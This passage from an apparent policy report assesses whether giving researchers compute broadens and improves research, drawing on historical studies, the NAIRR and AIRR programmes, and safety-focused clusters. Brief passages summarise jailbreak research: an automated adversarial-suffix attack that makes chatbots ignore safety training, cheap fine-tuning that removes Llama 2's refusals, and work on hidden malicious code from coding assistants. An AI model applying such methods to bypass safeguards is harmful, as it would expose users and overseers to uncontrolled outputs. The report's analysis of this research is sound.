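Newcomers appear to have gained far more than experts, but the outsider column has a serious flaw. To count as an outsider, a researcher had to publish at least one motion-sensing paper after the launch, and people who publish a lot are more likely to do so. Suppose every computer science paper has a 5 percent chance of involving motion sensing. A researcher who writes four papers after the launch would have about a 19 percent chance of counting as an outsider, and one who writes twelve would have a 46 percent chance. Outsiders would then be unusually productive on average even if the Kinect had no effect. Matching on earlier output doesn't solve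 this, because the selection depends on later output.

The same flaw could explain why outsiders also wrote 36 percent more papers unrelated to motion sensing, though Furman and Teodoridis see this as a sign that the technology helped with all of their work. The insider estimate is more reliable because membership in that group depended on researchers' earlier papers. Among insiders, those who had specialised most in motion sensing widened their range of topics more than the others.

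Some evidence of new entrants avoids the selection problem. Among authors new to the database the study used, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1 percent in 2010 to 2.5 percent in 2014. This comparison has no control group, so part of the rise may have come from growing interest in robotics and virtual reality.

The results on topics concern the range of each researcher's work, not that of the field. One outsider who had worked on sound waves broadened their range by using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants. But if thousands of researchers in sound, robotics and medicine all start using the same device, each works on a wider range of topics while their work as a whole becomes more alike. Something similar may have happened with BERT.

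The Kinect reduced the need for skill as well as money, and Furman and Teodoridis can't fully separate the two effects. Because it replaced skill, it is more like an open-weight model than time on a cluster. Someone who downloads a trained model gets the result of work they could not have done themselves, whereas someone who receives 10,000 GPU-hours still has to know how to use them.

### Freer use of engineered mice

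Biologists use mice with altered genes to study disease. In the 1990s, intellectual property restrictions made some of these mice hard to get, until the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the company DuPont that removed many of these restrictions. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) uses difference-in-differences to compare later research on mice covered by the agreements with research on other engineered mice.

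Research using the newly available mice increased by 22 to 43 percent, according to Furman and Teodoridis's summary of the study. Murray and colleagues found that most of the growth came from researchers taking more varied directions. Institutions that had never worked with the mice increased their research on them faster than institutions that had, as Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) report in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*. This is probably because scientists could usually share a colleague's mouse, so the agreements mattered most where nobody had one.

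*Of Mice and Academics* found no fall in the creation of new mice after existing ones became easier to get, although having less control over how others used their mice might have discouraged people from creating them. The study's main weakness is that it tracks research on particular mice, not everything biologists did. A laboratory that switched from an unrestricted mouse to a newly available one would raise the estimate without doing any more research. This matters less for the finding on variety, because switching mice would not by itself widen the range of questions.

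### Early email

BITNET was a computer network that carried email between universities from 1981. It made contact between researchers easier but didn't give them more equipment, so its effects show what happens when isolation holds researchers back.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) compared the dates when universities joined BITNET, an early computer network, with their joint papers in seven leading engineering journals. Universities collaborated more after joining, and the middle tier gained most, largely by working more with top universities. The effect was greatest for pairs of universities in the same place, so email seems to have strengthened contacts between people who could also meet. The study counts only joint papers in these journals, so it misses much of what lower-ranked universities published and can't show whether total output rose.

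Ding and colleagues followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions. In their 2009 working paper, BITNET had no clear effect on the average scientist's output, but some groups gained:

- Women published about 13 percent more after their university joined.
- Scientists 9 to 14 years past their PhD published about 16 percent more.
- Output rose by 17 percent at universities ranked 26 to 50 and by 6 percent at those ranked lower, but there was no gain at the top 25.

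Gains in quality, however, were limited to the top 25 universities, where the average standing of the journals in which scientists published rose by about 11 percent. BITNET seems to have helped middle-ranked scientists publish more papers and top scientists publish in better journals.

The version published in 2010, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists. It does report a positive average effect of BITNET, and again finds larger gains for women and for scientists at less prestigious institutions. The average effect therefore depended on the sample or the method, while the differences between groups were more stable.

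Those differences are uncertain evidence because universities chose when to join, and only about half of those outside the top 50 had done so by 1990. The ones that joined may have been more ambitious than the ones that didn't, and their scientists might have published more anyway. In the working paper, the model used to compare groups also compares different scientists with one another, not just each scientist before and after their university joined.

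*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) later used patents to study the same network, BITNET. Inventors connected to a university patented substantially more after it joined, and the increase came from new teams of inventors. Like the results of Ding and colleagues, this suggests that the network helped mainly by connecting people with new collaborators.

### Money

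Funding is the most flexible form of support, since a researcher can use it for staff, data or compute. Ejermo and colleagues studied three Swedish colleges that became universities. Publications rose by 89 percent, but the likelihood that a researcher published anything did not increase, so the extra papers must have come mostly from people who would have published something anyway. With only three colleges, one successful recruitment drive could account for much of the rise. Becoming a university can also change an institution's reputation and the staff it attracts, so the effect can't all be credited to money.

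Nagaraj and Tranchero roughly compare spending on data access with spending on grants. They put the cost of a research data centre at up to $185,000 a year. For a medium-sized group of universities sharing one, they estimate that each $100,000 produced 3.14 extra papers in leading journals, compared with 0.48 from the same amount in National Science Foundation grants to economists. Under other estimates of what grants achieve, the centres produced as little as 1.7 times as many papers as grants for the same money.

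This comparison bears on Heim and Anderljung's question of whether researchers would do better with cash than with compute. It favours providing the resource over providing money only if the centres caused the gains among economists who never used the records. If those gains had some other cause, only about a quarter of the effect would remain, and the centres would produce between 0.4 and 1.6 times as many papers as grants. The costs also leave out the space that universities provide.

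### Who gains, and when topics widen

The studies differ most in what a newcomer still had to supply after the barrier fell. The table sets this beside the results.

| What changed | What a newcomer still needed | Who gained most | Effect on topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat images (Nagaraj and colleagues) | $2,500 per image, or a colleague willing to share | Lower-ranked universities and poorer countries | More places and subjects |
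| Census records (Nagaraj and Tranchero) | Approval, and time or an assistant in the secure room | Data-focused economists at or near a centre | A shift towards what the records cover |
| Kinect (Furman and Teodoridis) | $150 and some programming | Outsiders, though the estimate is probably too high | A wider range for each researcher |
| Engineered mice (Murray and colleagues) | A laboratory that could keep mice | New researchers and institutions | More varied follow-on research |
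| BITNET (Agrawal and Goldfarb; Ding and colleagues) | Collaborators at other universities | Middle-ranked universities; women | Not measured |

Newcomers gain when price or permission was the main obstacle and they can supply everything else they need. Landsat's new users already knew the places and subjects they wanted to study, and biologists without the restricted mice already had laboratories. When using a resource takes staff, training or travel, people who already have those things gain more. The economists who used census records from a distance usually had grants to pay assistants, and the Swedish results fit this pattern.

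In the BITNET studies, email added little to the output of top universities, where researchers already had well-connected colleagues. Ding and colleagues suggest that some scientists at the lowest-ranked universities may have been too isolated and short of resources to benefit much. The largest gains went to universities in between, where people could do the work but lacked contacts. In AI, the equivalent would be a group that has trained small models and knows which larger experiment it wants to run, but has only four GPUs.

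Research topics widen when a resource can be used to study many kinds of question and new users bring their own. Landsat images cover the whole planet, so researchers in Sichuan and Brazil could use them for unrelated purposes. Census records suit a more limited set of questions, and economists moved towards those. Broader access to compute could have either effect, depending on whether new users train models to study their own questions or all adapt the same open-weight model, which is cheaper and easier.

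Broadening access to compute probably has a larger downside than these studies suggest, because existing users can lose out. Existing Landsat users lost nothing when newcomers arrived, and may have gained from a larger field. On a cluster that is already full, GPU-hours for new users come out of someone else's allocation, as they did on XSEDE. A programme can therefore release datasets, software and trained models to everyone without choosing between groups, but when it distributes compute, it has to weigh what newcomers would do with the time against what existing users would lose. None of these studies measured that loss.

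## What national research computers have reported

The United States and the United Kingdom both run national programmes that give AI researchers access to compute. Both have published results, mostly counts of projects and users, descriptions of a few successful projects, or users' opinions. These can show that a programme is well used, but they are weak evidence of whether research changed.

### The American pilot

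The task force that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) argued that wider access would broaden the range of AI researchers and their approaches (NAIRR Task Force, 2022). It also expected progress in areas such as AI auditing, testing and safety, as well as new ideas "that would not otherwise materialize".

The NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024, as President Biden's executive order on AI required. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, cloud credits, datasets, models and software, and the pilot has no supercomputer of its own. Researchers and teachers in the United States apply for these resources through one website. Thirteen agencies and 28 private contributors were taking part by the pilot's second anniversary, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

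Some of the contributions are tools for testing AI. NSF lists test methods, datasets and evaluation methods from the Food and Drug Administration, and a "responsible AI toolkit" from the Department of Defense. Any number of researchers can use these at once, as with the Landsat images.

The first awards went to 35 projects in May 2024. Twenty-seven got time on NSF-funded systems, such as the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The other eight used the Department of Energy's machines, including the Summit supercomputer. Delta and Summit were already running before the pilot began, so these awards moved existing compute to AI projects without adding to the national supply. Other users of the two machines presumably got a little less. The companies' contributions are more likely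 to have added to the supply.

#### How much compute the teams got

The early contributions gave projects access to about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one machine in a cluster, often with several GPUs). CSET left out 750,000 of these because they weren't assigned to a particular system, and estimated that the rest came to about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. That is probably enough to train GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first version of ChatGPT) once, but not GPT-4.

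An H100 does at most about 10<sup>15</sup> of these calculations a second, so the total is roughly 900,000 H100-hours. The pilot's machines, together about as powerful as 5,000 H100s, could do that much computing in about a week, so AI projects used only a small share of their time.

The pilot had supported more than 600 research teams by its second anniversary. Split equally among 600 teams, those 900,000 hours would have given each team one H100 for about two months, enough to pre-train a one-billion-parameter model about twice on Khandelwal and colleagues' timings. The real average was probably higher, since the pilot added resources after CSET made its estimate, and some teams will have received far more than others. Even so, few teams can have had enough for repeated experiments on large models.

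#### Whether the calls favoured safety

The pilot's first call favoured safety, at least in its wording. NSF and the Department of Energy invited projects "focused on advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NSF's launch announcement listed healthcare and environmental and infrastructure sustainability as the pilot's other early priorities.

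The winners came from a range of fields. ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects* lists work on the safety and security of language models, as well as on identifying farm pests and protecting medical images. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the teams came from clinical medicine, agriculture and biochemistry as well as computer science. Stanford's two projects were on robotics and computer vision in hospitals.

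Even a round for safe and trustworthy AI produced a good deal of work that doesn't count as safety research, because "trustworthy" is broad enough to cover accuracy, privacy and fairness. Researchers in almost any applied field could therefore make a reasonable case for a project. A program that recognises beetles, for example, may be very useful to farmers, but its purpose is not to find, understand or reduce harm from AI.

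Later calls were broader. One, in a copy on the grants website Granted AI, listed training an "AI-savvy workforce" among its priorities. Under the same call, projects in other areas of AI research and applications "may secondarily be considered". The official case for the programme has also shifted. In 2024 the programme was part of an executive order on safety, but NSF's anniversary article stressed economic competitiveness and linked the programme to the White House's AI Action Plan.

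#### What the anniversary article describes

The anniversary article presents five projects:

- Researchers at an agricultural AI institute trained a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using 134 million pairs of images and text.
- A team at the University of California San Diego is building a model to help plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer.
- Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into writing hidden malicious code while their output looked normal.
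- Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models.
- A Cornell team built a simulated environment that tests how well AI systems can tie and untie knots. The systems did well on simple knots and worse on complex ones.

Two of the five examples, the work on coding assistants and on models' internals, are intended as safety research. The Cornell project tests AI for skill rather than harm. NSF picked the five from more than 600, so they don't show what share of the whole programme is safety work.

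The Northeastern project may matter more than its single entry suggests because, if it works as planned, one allocation will support interpretability research by many people who could not run such models themselves. But NSF was describing benefits it expected, and the project is an NSF facility, so it might have found compute elsewhere.

The article gives no count of safety projects. NAIRR publishes a list of its awards, linked from its home page, so outsiders could estimate the number without reading every entry. If someone classified a random 100 of the awards by purpose and found 15 safety projects, the true share would probably lie between 9 and 23 percent. That would be precise enough to distinguish a programme that does some safety work from one that does almost none. Repeating the exercise for each year's awards would show whether the share fell once the calls broadened.

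#### Users, states and students

NAIRR had more than 670 research projects and 67 classroom awards, according to a March 2026 copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki. MeriTalk reported that the programme had supported more than 800 projects by September.

NSF also reports users in all 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. This is a loose measure of participant diversity, because a state counts if just one team there has an award. Eight hundred projects could cover every state even if 750 of them were in California. A better kind of measure is Allen and Taufer's finding that 71 percent of users came from the most research-intensive universities. NSF's article includes no equivalent figure for NAIRR.

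The pilot has reached more than 6,000 students. Classroom awards do little for research output in the short term, but they address the shortage of skilled people, which most respondents in CSET's survey ranked above the shortage of compute. A student who learns to run a training job on a shared cluster may contribute more to a small university's research in five years than a one-off allocation to the student's lecturer.

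Preston Smith, who runs Purdue University's advanced computing centre, told a conference session that NAIRR has two kinds of user, those who already know high-performance computing and scientists from other fields who are just learning to apply AI. Government Technology, which covered the session, reported that newcomers often can't tell which of the many resources suits their work. It also reported that a shortage of GPUs limits both groups, so they compete for the same hours.

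In September 2026, NSF announced a new NAIRR Operations Center, which may help with the confusion. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will run the website, coordinate the organisations that supply the resources, train users and move suitable parts of the pilot into a permanent system. NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which combine access to compute with training. NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would provide it.

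### The British AI Research Resource

The British government made safety part of its case for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from the beginning. When it announced the first phase in late 2023, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the Dawn cluster in Cambridge would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety" (*£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from UKRI, the government's main research funder).

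In February 2025 the UK government also awarded a contract to monitor and evaluate a £250 million programme, according to the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025). The full wording, in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, includes assessing whether better access to compute had led to greater scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI and "safer AI". The consultancy London Economics won the contract for £265,224, about 0.1% of the programme's cost. The UK is unusual in having listed safer AI in advance as a result to look for.

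#### What a British award can pay for

AIRR's Bristol cluster, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, and Dawn began with 1,024 Intel GPUs. An OECD catalogue entry, *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), describes three ways to apply. The last column of the table gives the number of GPUs each award would keep running day and night.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs running nonstop |
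|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities or industry | up to 10,000 | 3 months | about 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium organisations developing AI products | up to 20,000 | 3 months | about 9 |
| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |

A Gateway award is close to what the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had, except that the chips are newer and the team can use them for three months. It would support the six-run experiment on violent training text described earlier with a one-billion-parameter model, but not with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The largest Innovator award could support about 24 training runs of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A British team with a good application can therefore do the kind of controlled pre-training experiment that most academics lack the compute for.

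None of the three routes is specifically for safety research. All projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, so AIRR can spread research across British institutions but does little to spread it across countries.

A separate call in June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), sought work that would not be possible without Isambard-AI and teams that had the expertise but lacked compute. These criteria are sensible and match two steps in the argument for access. But applicants can see which answers will win, and a panel cannot easily check whether a group could have found the GPUs elsewhere.

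#### What the evaluation found

London Economics' November 2026 evaluation covers AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation. According to Salmon, the evaluators judged the first stage a success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 universities. The vast majority of surveyed users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access.

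The government calls this a baseline evaluation, and research had little time to change before it. AIRR launched as a working service in July 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, Isambard-AI was still under construction and early users of Dawn had about 400 chips. Half of foundation model projects take four months or less, so some teams could have finished one by the time the evaluators surveyed them. Few could have published it, and fewer still could have seen whether anyone used the results.

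The two-fifths of users who credited AIRR with new innovations, products or services are a share of all users, including companies, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 414 university projects led to something new. The phrase "innovations, products or services" also suits companies better than scientists. A start-up that improves its customer-service software has produced a new product, but a university group that spends three months finding out that a popular method for detecting deception in models doesn't work might well answer no, even though that is a valuable safety result.

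A hospital team could also honestly credit AIRR with a new tool for reading X-rays that it would otherwise have built two months later on the hospital's own GPUs. Salmon reports no comparison with unsuccessful applicants or with similar researchers who never applied. London Economics may have collected more evidence on this point than Salmon's news article describes.

The same caution applies to safety. "Safer AI" was one of the four results in the contract, but Salmon's account of the findings covers speed, satisfaction, innovation, skills and partnerships between universities and industry, not safety. The examples that public bodies publicise also focus on other subjects. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology highlighted Dawn's contribution to personalised cancer vaccines and environmental research. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer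 is driving breakthroughs* emphasised engineering for clean energy, aerospace and defence. This doesn't show that safety work on the machines is rare, because press officers are more likely to publicise cancer vaccines than a paper on model deception.

#### Spread across universities and subjects

The 43 universities are a minority of the UK's well over a hundred, though they probably include most of those that do much AI research. They averaged nearly ten projects each, but the average doesn't show how evenly the projects were spread. For example, the total would also be 414 if five universities had 60 projects each and the other 38 had three each.

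Other counts of projects are hard to reconcile with this one. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology credited Dawn alone with more than 350 projects. If the evaluation's 414 covers both clusters, either Isambard-AI had supported very few university projects or the two totals cover different periods and users. Dawn had early users before AIRR formally opened, which may explain the difference. Because these totals don't match within one country, comparisons between countries may be unreliable.

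The best evidence on subjects comes from a different report, the Technopolis study of demand for AI compute. It analysed five years of publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. Technopolis concluded that AI is now a tool for every discipline and that future demand for compute will be spread widely. Growth from a small base can look dramatic, however. A field that goes from 100 AI papers to 300 has tripled its count, but a field that goes from 10,000 to 15,000 has added 25 times as many papers. References to AI also don't measure use of compute, since a historian can write about chatbots without a GPU. And the growth was across all British research, most of which never used a national cluster, so it can't be an effect of AIRR.

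#### Enough capacity, at first

AIRR's capacity met demand in its first months, which is relevant to the argument that British academics were short of compute. If free GPU-hours were available and some universities still had no projects, something other than a shortage of compute was holding those universities back. Their researchers may have been unaware of the scheme, lacked the skills to use it, or had no project that needed it. Gateway's limit of 10,000 GPU-hours may also have been too low to interest teams with big plans, while teams with small plans may not have needed that much.

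That slack is now disappearing. The evaluators saw signs that capacity was beginning to limit demand, mainly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, gives start-ups compute on the same machines. Academics and start-ups will then compete for computing time. Unless the programme reserves some for safety work, a project that finds a flaw in someone else's product may find it harder to win time, because a start-up's benefits are easier to value in pounds.

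### Putting a price on the benefits

A companion report to the AIRR evaluation gives a central estimate of £6 in economic return for every £1 of public spending on AI compute in the UK. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, opened in 2021. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) puts the supercomputer's benefits over five years at more than £4.2 billion, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding.

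ARCHER2 runs mostly on CPUs and serves fields such as materials science and climate modelling, so like XSEDE it is only a rough guide to AI research. But it has a longer record than AIRR, and an evaluation meant to measure results as well as use.

London Economics writes that ARCHER2 "enabled" these benefits, which could mean either that researchers used the machine in the work or that the work would not have happened without it. The first meaning gives a much larger number. Economists usually make such estimates by multiplying the value of the research that used a facility by a figure from other studies for how much research benefits the wider economy, then deciding how much of the result to credit to the facility. If the £8.30 estimate credits ARCHER2 with all of the benefits, but half of the work would have gone ahead on other machines, the true return would be £4.15. The machine would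 still pay for itself if only an eighth of the benefits depended on it. A return above £1 can therefore justify the spending without showing that the compute changed much.

A financial return doesn't measure how safe or diverse research is. Suppose one team on a national cluster builds a profitable chatbot, and another shows that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The chatbot adds to the return, but the safety finding may reduce it, since the company loses sales while it fixes the problem. The same return could also come from one large industry or 50 small ones, so it doesn't indicate how varied the research is.

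### Records that would test the claim

The programmes' results provide mostly indirect evidence about the five steps in the argument for access. The right-hand column of the table lists records that would test each step properly.

| Step | What the programmes have reported | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lacked compute | NSF says some work was otherwise "difficult or impossible"; AIRR met demand at first | The hardware each applicant could already use |
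| Access reached people who lacked it | NAIRR has users in 50 states; AIRR has projects at 43 universities | The share of GPU-hours that went to people with no earlier access |
| They did more or different research | Two-fifths of AIRR's users report new innovations, products or services | Each team's papers and topics before and after the award |
| Some of it was safety research | Two of NSF's five chosen examples | Every award classified by purpose |
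| It would not have happened otherwise | The opinions of users and officials | The same records for unsuccessful applicants |

With very little extra work, programmes could get much of this from their application forms by asking what hardware the team already has and what it will do if the application fails. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their need, so asking again after the award, when the answer can no longer affect the decision, would be more reliable. The papers of successful and unsuccessful applicants are public, and matching them to a list of names is routine. A later section discusses how to compare the two groups fairly.

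The share of a programme devoted to safety research also depends on whether it is measured in projects or GPU-hours. For example, 15 new teams might each use a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours to test open-weight models for dangerous behaviour, while one engineering partnership uses an Innovator award of 150,000 to design turbine blades. Safety research would then make up 15 of the 16 projects but only half of the compute. If the partnership did safety research and the 15 teams did not, safety would account for one project in 16 and still half of the compute. A programme that reported only its number of safety projects would appear to support far more safety research in the first case, although the compute used for it was the same in both.

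## Compute given specifically for safety research

A programme open to all AI research will probably produce safety research in proportion to the share of its users who already do it. That share is small, although it has grown quickly.

### How much AI research concerns safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks scientific publications, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. ETO also found in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety research grew by 312 percent over the period. Its share stayed small because other AI research grew too.

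ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines AI safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, explainability, bias, monitoring and even training users. It excludes work that only makes AI more accurate or efficient, and work that uses AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as detecting intruders on a computer network. CSET staff sorted a sample of articles by hand, ETO wrote rules that roughly reproduced their choices, and a classifier trained with those rules sorted the rest.

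The count depends heavily on that classifier. In ETO's earlier figures, for 2018 to 2023, authors at American organisations contributed to about 13,500 of the 45,000 articles. ETO's *AI safety*, a newer set of tables for 2019 to 2024, lists only 11,829 such articles. The later period should have a higher count, so ETO has probably changed its data or its classifier.

A narrower definition applied to a different set of papers gives a higher share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to separate safety research from work on truthfulness, reliability, fairness or general capabilities. Safety research made up 0.3 percent of the papers in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

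The two counts cover different years and kinds of research. ETO's figure stops in 2023 and includes every field that uses AI, while the conferences mostly attract people who build and study models. Abstracts can also be misleading, since authors may mention safety because it has become fashionable. The 2 percent figure is probably the better guide for a national cluster that serves biologists and engineers, and the 8 percent figure for a cluster in a machine learning department.

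Most of the growth came from people with no known link to safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a connection to a safety organisation, programme or funder that the team tracked, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of such connections, which is too few to change this result. Safety research can therefore grow a great deal without dedicated schemes, though the count doesn't show whose compute the new researchers used.

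### A general and a targeted programme compared

Suppose a general access programme leads researchers to write 1,000 papers that they would not otherwise have written. Of these, 20 would be safety papers at ETO's 2 percent rate, or 83 at the conferences' 8.3 percent.

A compute programme targeted at safety starts with a much higher share of safety research than a general one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a cluster for safety research only. CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024) credits the cluster with 77 papers in 2024. The cluster has 256 A100s, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. If all of them had run every hour of the year, they would have supplied about 2.2 million GPU-hours, so the papers used at most about 29,000 each on average.

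If the general programme's papers each took as much compute as the targeted programme's, 1,000 of them would need 29 million GPU-hours, or 13 years of the CAIS cluster. The general programme would use about 1.5 million GPU-hours per safety paper if 2 percent of its papers were on safety, or 350,000 if 8.3 percent were. The targeted programme would therefore produce 12 to 50 times as many safety papers from the same compute.

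That advantage shrinks under other assumptions. Most AI papers use about four GPUs, so a general programme's papers might need only a tenth as much compute. At the 8.3 percent share, a safety paper from the general programme would then take about 35,000 GPU-hours, nearly the same as one from the targeted programme. The comparison also assumes 1,000 extra papers from the general programme, whereas the 77 are all the papers that used the CAIS cluster, including any that the teams would have written without it. Targeting still looks like the better way to get safety papers, but the size of the advantage depends on who would use the general programme and for what.

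### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its compute cluster in February 2023. By that November, the cluster had about 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers, according to CAIS (2023). By the end of 2024, it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, which other researchers had cited more than 4,000 times. That is an average of about 37 citations per paper, although a few papers could account for most of them.

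Besides providing GPUs, CAIS employs a team to help the cluster's users and stores popular open-weight models and datasets on the machines, so that each group doesn't have to download its own copies. This reduces each group's need for an engineer.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) *New Project Approval Form* requires users to get approval for each project. A lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without further approval, and there is no cap on GPU-hours. CAIS reviews projects three times a year, just after the deadlines of the big conferences, and considers a team's earlier output when the team asks for more time. This timing makes sense for researchers who publish at conferences, but it best suits projects that lead to a paper within four or eight months.

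Access has since become narrower. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) takes new outside applications for its cluster only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. The page lists 16 academics the cluster has supported. Twelve work in the United States, four of them at Berkeley or Stanford. The list is partial, and CAIS also gives limited access to early-career researchers and people in training programmes. Still, the list resembles the pattern on national computers, where most users come from well-known research universities.

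In a CAIS survey of users, 70 percent of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it had significantly sped up their work. These figures are more favourable than those for the UK's AI Research Resource, as one would expect from users with a specific need. But CAIS did not say how many replied, and the laboratories were answering the organisation that decides whether to renew their access.

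#### What the compute was for

Three papers from the cluster show how differently safety researchers use compute.

Zou, Wang and colleagues developed an automated way to make chatbots ignore their safety training. Their program adds a string of text to a harmful request and improves the string in steps. At each step, it uses the internals of an open-weight model to pick out promising changes, tests hundreds of them and keeps the best. The compute went to running already trained models, and several hundred steps can take more than 100,000 runs for a single request. The resulting strings also worked on GPT-4, whose internals the team could not access.

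Casper, Schulze and colleagues worked on defending models against attacks nobody has thought of. Ordinary adversarial training does little against these because it trains a model to resist known attacks. Their method, latent adversarial training, searches for the disturbance to the model's internal calculations that makes it behave worst, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Because the search is repeated at every training step, training takes several times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and the team had to repeat the training for different models and settings to compare the method with ordinary adversarial training.

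With a budget of a few hundred dollars, Gade, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, until it refused less than 1 percent of them. At the price that Khandelwal and colleagues quoted for reserving A100s, $300 buys about 160 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a week, so a researcher could have done this work without a cluster. The finding was that removing the safeguards cost so little that almost anyone could do it, and CAIS reports that this came up in discussions in the US Congress.

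Some papers on the list are not safety research by ETO's definition or the one used here. For example, Chen, Ding and Wagner proposed better ways to detect malware on Android phones, which uses AI to reduce harm from other software but would not make AI systems safer. So even a programme that approves every project in advance has a safety share somewhat below 100 percent.

HarmBench, which CAIS researchers and others built using the cluster, is a standard set of tests for programs that try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. CAIS reports that the American and British AI safety institutes relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This is one of the few documented links between an access programme's compute and a safety decision about a real product, though CAIS was using its own machines and might have built HarmBench without the programme.

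### Grants that include compute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, offers compute as well as money through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The offer included up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply compute.

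The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

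The announcement of the 60 awards does not include a total for compute, so it is unclear how much the projects received. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute promised applicants a "substantial compute budget" with Amazon and other providers, and dedicated hardware for projects that needed it for security. In *How to apply*, it said staff would combine cash, credits and expert advice to suit each project. If the projects shared the whole £5 million equally, each would get about £83,000. At the A100 price above, £5 million would buy roughly 3.6 million GPU-hours, about as many as the CAIS cluster provides in a year and a half. It would buy fewer if the projects paid hourly rates.

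The number of applications shows that many researchers want to work on alignment, but not that compute was what they lacked. They were also applying for salaries and expert help, and in CSET's survey more researchers wanted grants than compute. Results are some way off, because the UK AI Security Institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months. It had planned another round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

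Schmidt Sciences lets academics choose how they receive compute. Its first round of safety grants shared $10 million among 27 projects, and it arranged time on the CAIS cluster and credits for OpenAI's models. Its 2026 call offered grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more. Applicants could ask for either money to buy compute or time on Schmidt's own machines, and could also get software engineers and model credits. Offering this choice partly answers Heim and Anderljung's question of whether cash would be better.

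Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies have weak incentives to pay for basic safety research, because its benefits go to everyone and arrive slowly. It says that large projects need compute, time and expertise from several fields. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* describes two of the funded projects at the University of Illinois. Kang is measuring how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks. Li is building a simulated environment that attacks AI systems automatically, partly to learn how much model access different kinds of test require.

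The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several charities in 2023, chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The announcement doesn't mention compute. The grants averaged over $450,000, so the recipients could presumably have bought some, but several of the projects would have had little use for it. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the main expense in such a study is recruiting and paying participants.

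### Which safety work needs a lot of compute

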